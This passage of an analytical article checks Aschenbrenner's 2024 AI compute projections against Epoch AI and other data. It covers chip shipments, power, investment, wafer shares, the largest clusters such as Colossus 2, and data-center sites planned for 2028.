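Aschenbrenner allowed a margin of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of 3.2, on the computing that a trillion dollars would buy. All but the first two disagreements are smaller than that. He applied the margin only to that quantity and only upward, from a cluster 4 orders of magnitude larger than GPT-4's to one 4.5 orders larger.

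The first disagreement on the list is the largest but probably the least harmful, since the electricity and wafer columns don't depend on the number of H100e. The disagreement between a trillion dollars and 100 GW is harder to excuse, and Aschenbrenner's margin of error doesn't resolve it. If a trillion dollars buys 316 million H100e, they draw 316 GW at 1 kW each. If they are efficient enough to draw only 100 GW, each uses 0.32 kW, but the cluster still costs $10 billion per gigawatt, because that price doesn't depend on how much computing the money buys.

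His other reply is that developers would use an unexpected gain in efficiency to get more computing from the same power. This is consistent with his 100 GW figure but not with his trillion-dollar one, because 100 GW costs $3–5 trillion at published prices, however capable the chips are. Unless its owner spread the cost over several years, the cluster would take well over a third of the $8 trillion he expected the whole world to invest in 2030, or more than half at the upper end.

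Dropping the 100 GW assumption causes fewer problems, because a trillion dollars' worth of Rubins would supply roughly 100 million H100e, measured on 8-bit arithmetic, while drawing 20–33 GW.

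## How the 2024 and 2026 projections compare with what was built

Aschenbrenner's projections for 2024 and 2026 have held up well. Chipmakers shipped a little over 5 million H100e in 2024, at the bottom of his range, and are on course to ship roughly 33 million in 2026, which fits his projection of "tens of millions". In June 2026 a single site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, passed 1 million H100e at about 1 GW, as his cluster table projected for that year. But the sites that companies are building for 2028 are much smaller than the 10 GW cluster he expected.

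### Shipments, power and investment

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates sales of each chip by quarter, and its entries for the first three quarters of 2024 total 3.4 million H100e. In the fourth quarter, Nvidia and Google sold about 1.5 million, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei would add 0.3 million if they matched their third-quarter sales. That makes about 5.2 million for the year. The true figure may be slightly lower, since Epoch AI later cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million (*Changelog*).

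Aschenbrenner assumed about 5 million Nvidia GPUs in 2024, but Epoch AI's figures give 3.8 million. Nearly a million of these were H20s, a much slower version for the Chinese market, each equivalent to only 0.15 of an H100.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts cumulative sales through the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. Subtracting 1.6 million for 2022 and 2023 and 5.2 million for 2024 leaves about 13 million for 2025.

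The fourth quarter of 2025 is the latest with figures for every large chipmaker. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia and 976,000 for Google, out of a total of 4.5 million. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2026, the year's shipments would be 33 million H100e, compared with 18 million if there were no growth.

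| Year | Essays (H100e) | Estimated shipments (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5–10 million | ~5 million |
| 2025 | – | ~13 million |
| 2026 | tens of millions (about 25 million, from the investment column) | ~33 million at the recent growth rate, 18 million with none |

Partial data for 2026 support the higher figure. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is twice Google's total from three quarters earlier, or growth of about 2.6 times a year. Growth may have slowed elsewhere, though, because Nvidia was between chip generations and had not recorded any Rubin sales by July.

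Epoch AI's use of 8-bit H100-equivalents (H100e) makes little difference before Rubin. It matters more that *AI Chip Sales* counts delivered chips, which may not be running yet, and that most of its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Shipments in 2024 could easily have been below 5 million.

The other totals for 2026 also look on schedule or slightly ahead. Dylan Patel's estimate of 30 GW of new AI capacity equals 6% of average US electricity production, compared with 5% in the essays. That is 0.9 kW for each of 33 million H100e, close to Aschenbrenner's 1 kW.

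Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or about $430 billion a year if GDP was $31 trillion. The US has received 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022. If it also accounts for 72% of the spending, global spending was about $600 billion a year, compared with the $500 billion Aschenbrenner projected.

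### AI's share of logic wafers

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI chips from the four largest designers used about 11% of the world's 3 and 5 nm logic wafers in both 2024 and 2025. Another Epoch AI analysis, which uses an earlier production window, gives 12% for 2025. The 11% figure is better here because it covers both years with one method.

Aschenbrenner's table divides each year's demand by TSMC's 2024 capacity, so its percentages differ from shares of world output. Eleven percent of world output comes to about 270,000 wafers in 2024 and 420,000 in 2025. Those are 9% and 14% of the 3.0 million wafers a year that he gave as TSMC's capacity without 7 nm, so his projection of 5–10% for 2024 was right.

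Shipments were at the bottom of his range in 2024 while wafer use was near the top, because each wafer supplied less computing than he assumed. Dividing the year's shipments by its wafers gives 19 H100e per wafer, compared with his 35. The figure is low partly because an H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 but supplies less computing, and partly because many of the wafers TSMC finished late in 2024 went into chips sold in 2025. The same calculation gives about 31 for 2025.

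Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026. Epoch AI's much lower share, 11%, is not directly comparable. Chiam and colleagues include processors and networking chips, while Epoch AI counts only accelerators from the four designers. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are also all moving their accelerators to 3 nm, while 5 nm still makes up more of the total.

A share for both processes together takes several steps:

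- TSMC's reported 3 nm capacity rises from about 125,000 wafers a month to 180,000 during 2026, which gives 1.8 million for the year. AI's share is about 1.1 million.
- AI also uses 5 nm wafers, mostly for Blackwell. UBS expected Nvidia to make about 7.4 million GPUs in 2026. If 60% are Blackwells, their dies take about 250,000 wafers. The upper figure used here is 420,000, as many as Epoch AI's four designers used at both processes in 2025.
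- If TSMC keeps shipping 190,000 wafers a month at 5 nm and makes 90% of the world's total, world output at 3 and 5 nm is about 4.6 million.

AI's share is then 30–33%. Accelerators alone would take less, because their main dies account for about 42% of the 3 nm wafers Patel estimates for a gigawatt of Rubin systems. If that percentage holds for all 3 nm AI chips, accelerators take roughly 700,000 wafers in 2026, including those for Blackwell.

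| Year and chips counted | Essays' share | Logic wafers | Share of TSMC's 2024 capacity | Share of world 3 and 5 nm output that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, accelerators | 5–10% | 270,000 | 9% | 11% |
| 2025, accelerators | – | 420,000 | 14% | 11% |
| 2026, accelerators | 25% | ~700,000 | 23% | 15% |
| 2026, all AI chips | – | 1.35–1.5 million | 45–50% | 30–33% |

Aschenbrenner's 25% counts only accelerators, so it should be compared with the third row, which nearly matches it. That row is also the least certain, because the 42% comes from one system and from a wafer figure that Patel did not break down.

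Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of 3 nm output in 2027. At TSMC's planned capacity, that would be about 2.1 million wafers, or 70% of its 2024 capacity at 3 and 5 nm. The essays' trajectory implies about 50% for that year. But if only 42% of the 2.1 million wafers become accelerators, they would equal 29% of 2024 capacity, not counting accelerators made at 5 nm and 2 nm.

### The largest cluster

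Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* tracks the record for compute at a single site. The table below compares this record with Aschenbrenner's trend, with "~2024" and "~2026" taken as the middle of each year. The June 2026 entry comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and the November entry from Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

| Date | Largest site | H100e | Essays' trend (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
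| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 210,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 310,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 550,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 900,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.11 million | 950,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.48 million | 1.6 million |

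The projections closely match what was built. The record has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, and Aschenbrenner assumed 3.2-fold. The largest site also equals about 4% of the year's shipments, the same share as in his tables.

Colossus 2 also matched the 2026 row on power and cost. In June it had 946 MW of IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not the cooling. Epoch AI adds 20–50% for the whole facility, giving 1.1–1.4 GW. The estimated cost was $35.8 billion, within Aschenbrenner's "tens of billions". The site reached its H100e total with about 440,000 accelerators because SpaceXAI filled it with GB200s and GB300s, which are each more powerful than an H100.

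Power has grown more slowly than computing. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site's IT power grows 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months, whereas Aschenbrenner expected power to grow as fast as H100e. The site with the most power isn't always the one with the most computing. In early November, New Carlisle led on power with 1,037 MW but had only 818,000 H100e, and it needs about 50% more power per H100e than Colossus 2. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company filings. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time.

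However, a site isn't quite what Aschenbrenner meant by a training cluster. Epoch AI groups buildings into a site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 km apart, even if no network connects them. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, so a single training run may not have access to the whole site. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest training run might use 2.5 million H100e two years later if past growth continued. The essays' trend gives about 5 million for the largest cluster at that date.

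Counting several sites as one cluster would raise the total. Colossus 1, also in Memphis, has about 280,000 H100e, which brings its combined total with Colossus 2 to nearly 1.8 million. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin together have about 1.2 million, less than Colossus 2 alone. Either pair counts as one cluster only if its owner can run a single training job across both sites.

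Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the computing capacity of OpenAI's whole fleet at 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. By that measure, a developer passed 1 GW in 2025, before any single site did. But fleets also serve customers and run experiments, and OpenAI's is spread across several cloud companies' data centers, so a single site is the fairest match for the essays' table.

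### Earlier audits of the essays

An informal audit in June 2025 compared the essays' projections with public data one year after publication. It found that investment, chip production and electricity were roughly on schedule, but that the largest single cluster was behind by up to a factor of about three. On the projected trend, that cluster would have had about 300,000 H100e by then, while the largest training clusters the audit found had only 100,000 to 150,000.

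Epoch AI's later data suggest that the largest site, New Carlisle, was on time, since it reached 300,000 H100e that same month. The audit used a stricter test, which required chips on a single network that a company had acknowledged using for one training run. Companies rarely disclose that. The audit's verdict may still be right for training runs, but it doesn't show that construction had fallen behind.

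The audit also put AI's share of TSMC's leading-edge wafers at 6–7% in 2025, which looks too low. It used a Morgan Stanley forecast of 688,000 wafers for AI processors. To estimate all leading-edge wafers, it assumed that 70–80% of TSMC's 14–15 million wafers were at 7 nm or below. That percentage appears to be the share of TSMC's revenue from those processes. Advanced wafers cost far more than older ones, so they make up a much smaller share of wafers than of revenue.

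The calculation implies about 11 million advanced wafers a year, more than twice the 4.8 million in Aschenbrenner's footnote. Dividing 688,000 wafers by 4.8 million gives 14%, and dividing them by Epoch AI's estimate of world shipments at 3 and 5 nm gives 18%. Either result fits the essays' projected path better than the audit's figure did, although Morgan Stanley's forecast was well above the 420,000 wafers that Epoch AI's share implies.

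Later reviews contain less arithmetic. *Retrospective Book Review*, from autumn 2025, judged the trillion-dollar cluster to be on schedule, mainly because OpenAI's Stargate project was under way. This is weak evidence because Stargate was still at an early stage and spans several sites.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) found that the infrastructure forecasts had substantial support by May 2026. It credits Aschenbrenner with seeing early that power, not chips, would hold back the US buildout. As evidence, it cites manufacturers' order books that were full through 2027 and waits of up to six years for large gas turbines.

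Long waits for turbines show that power is scarce, but not that it is scarcer than chips. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues wrote that the industry had moved past earlier limits on packaging and data-center power and was "firmly in the silicon shortage phase", with the big cloud companies ready to spend more if they could get the chips. SpaceXAI bypassed the grid at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, but a developer short of 3 nm wafers has no comparable alternative to TSMC. On this evidence, Aschenbrenner was right that power would be difficult, but chips seem to have been the tighter limit by 2026.

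### Sites planned for 2028

None of the largest sites that Epoch AI expects companies to finish by 2028 comes close to 10 GW. The figures below are plans. Epoch AI lists a site only once construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely.

| Site | Planned IT power | Whole facility, at 20–50% more (calculated) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.26 GW | 2.7–3.4 GW | 2028 |
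| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1.93 GW | 2.3–2.9 GW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1.75 GW | 2.1–2.6 GW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1.63 GW | 2.0–2.4 GW | 2028 |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 1.53 GW | 1.8–2.3 GW | 2027 |

The largest would have about a third of the 10 GW in Aschenbrenner's 2028 row. Companies have announced bigger totals, but with later completion dates or none. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* gives 7.5 GW for the full Hyperion project in Louisiana and 5 GW for Stargate UAE, both still below 10 GW.

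The gap in computing depends on the number format. Epoch AI's mid-2026 projection gives Hyperion 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, over a third of the 10 million. The projection's power and computing figures fit a site filled with about 420,000 Rubins, which would supply only 1.7 million H100e in 16-bit arithmetic. The number format doesn't affect the close match between the essays' trend and the record so far, because the chips behind that match have the same H100e value on both measures.

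Plans can change quickly in either direction. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. But developers have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, so construction may not have started yet on a site that opens in late 2028. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 10 million H100e in mid-2028. Power is growing more slowly, and on its current trend would reach 10 GW around the end of that year.

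A company's whole fleet is more likely to reach that scale. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms have arranged to enable more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. An even split would give each developer more than 10 GW, but spread across many sites and all uses.

The early rows were accurate, but this is weaker evidence for the later rows than it seems. Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, three months before Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100s, so the 2024 row was closer to a description than a forecast. The 2026 row was a real test, but only one, because its columns rise together. When spending grew as fast as he expected, the other totals mostly followed.

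AI companies also met the 2026 projection partly by outbidding phone and PC makers for wafers. Once AI uses 86% of 3 nm output, little of it is left to take from other buyers, so further growth will depend on 2 nm production and new factories.

Money could also become a tighter limit. Colossus 2 had cost about $36 billion when it passed 1 million H100e, and the 2028 cluster would cost around $300 billion. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding. Epoch AI later concluded in a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but the 2028 cluster would be a much larger commitment than any site so far.

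If the same trends continued, computing at the largest site would reach 100 million H100e in mid-2030, but its power would not reach 100 GW until late 2031. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100e, 100 million H100e would cost $3.2 trillion.
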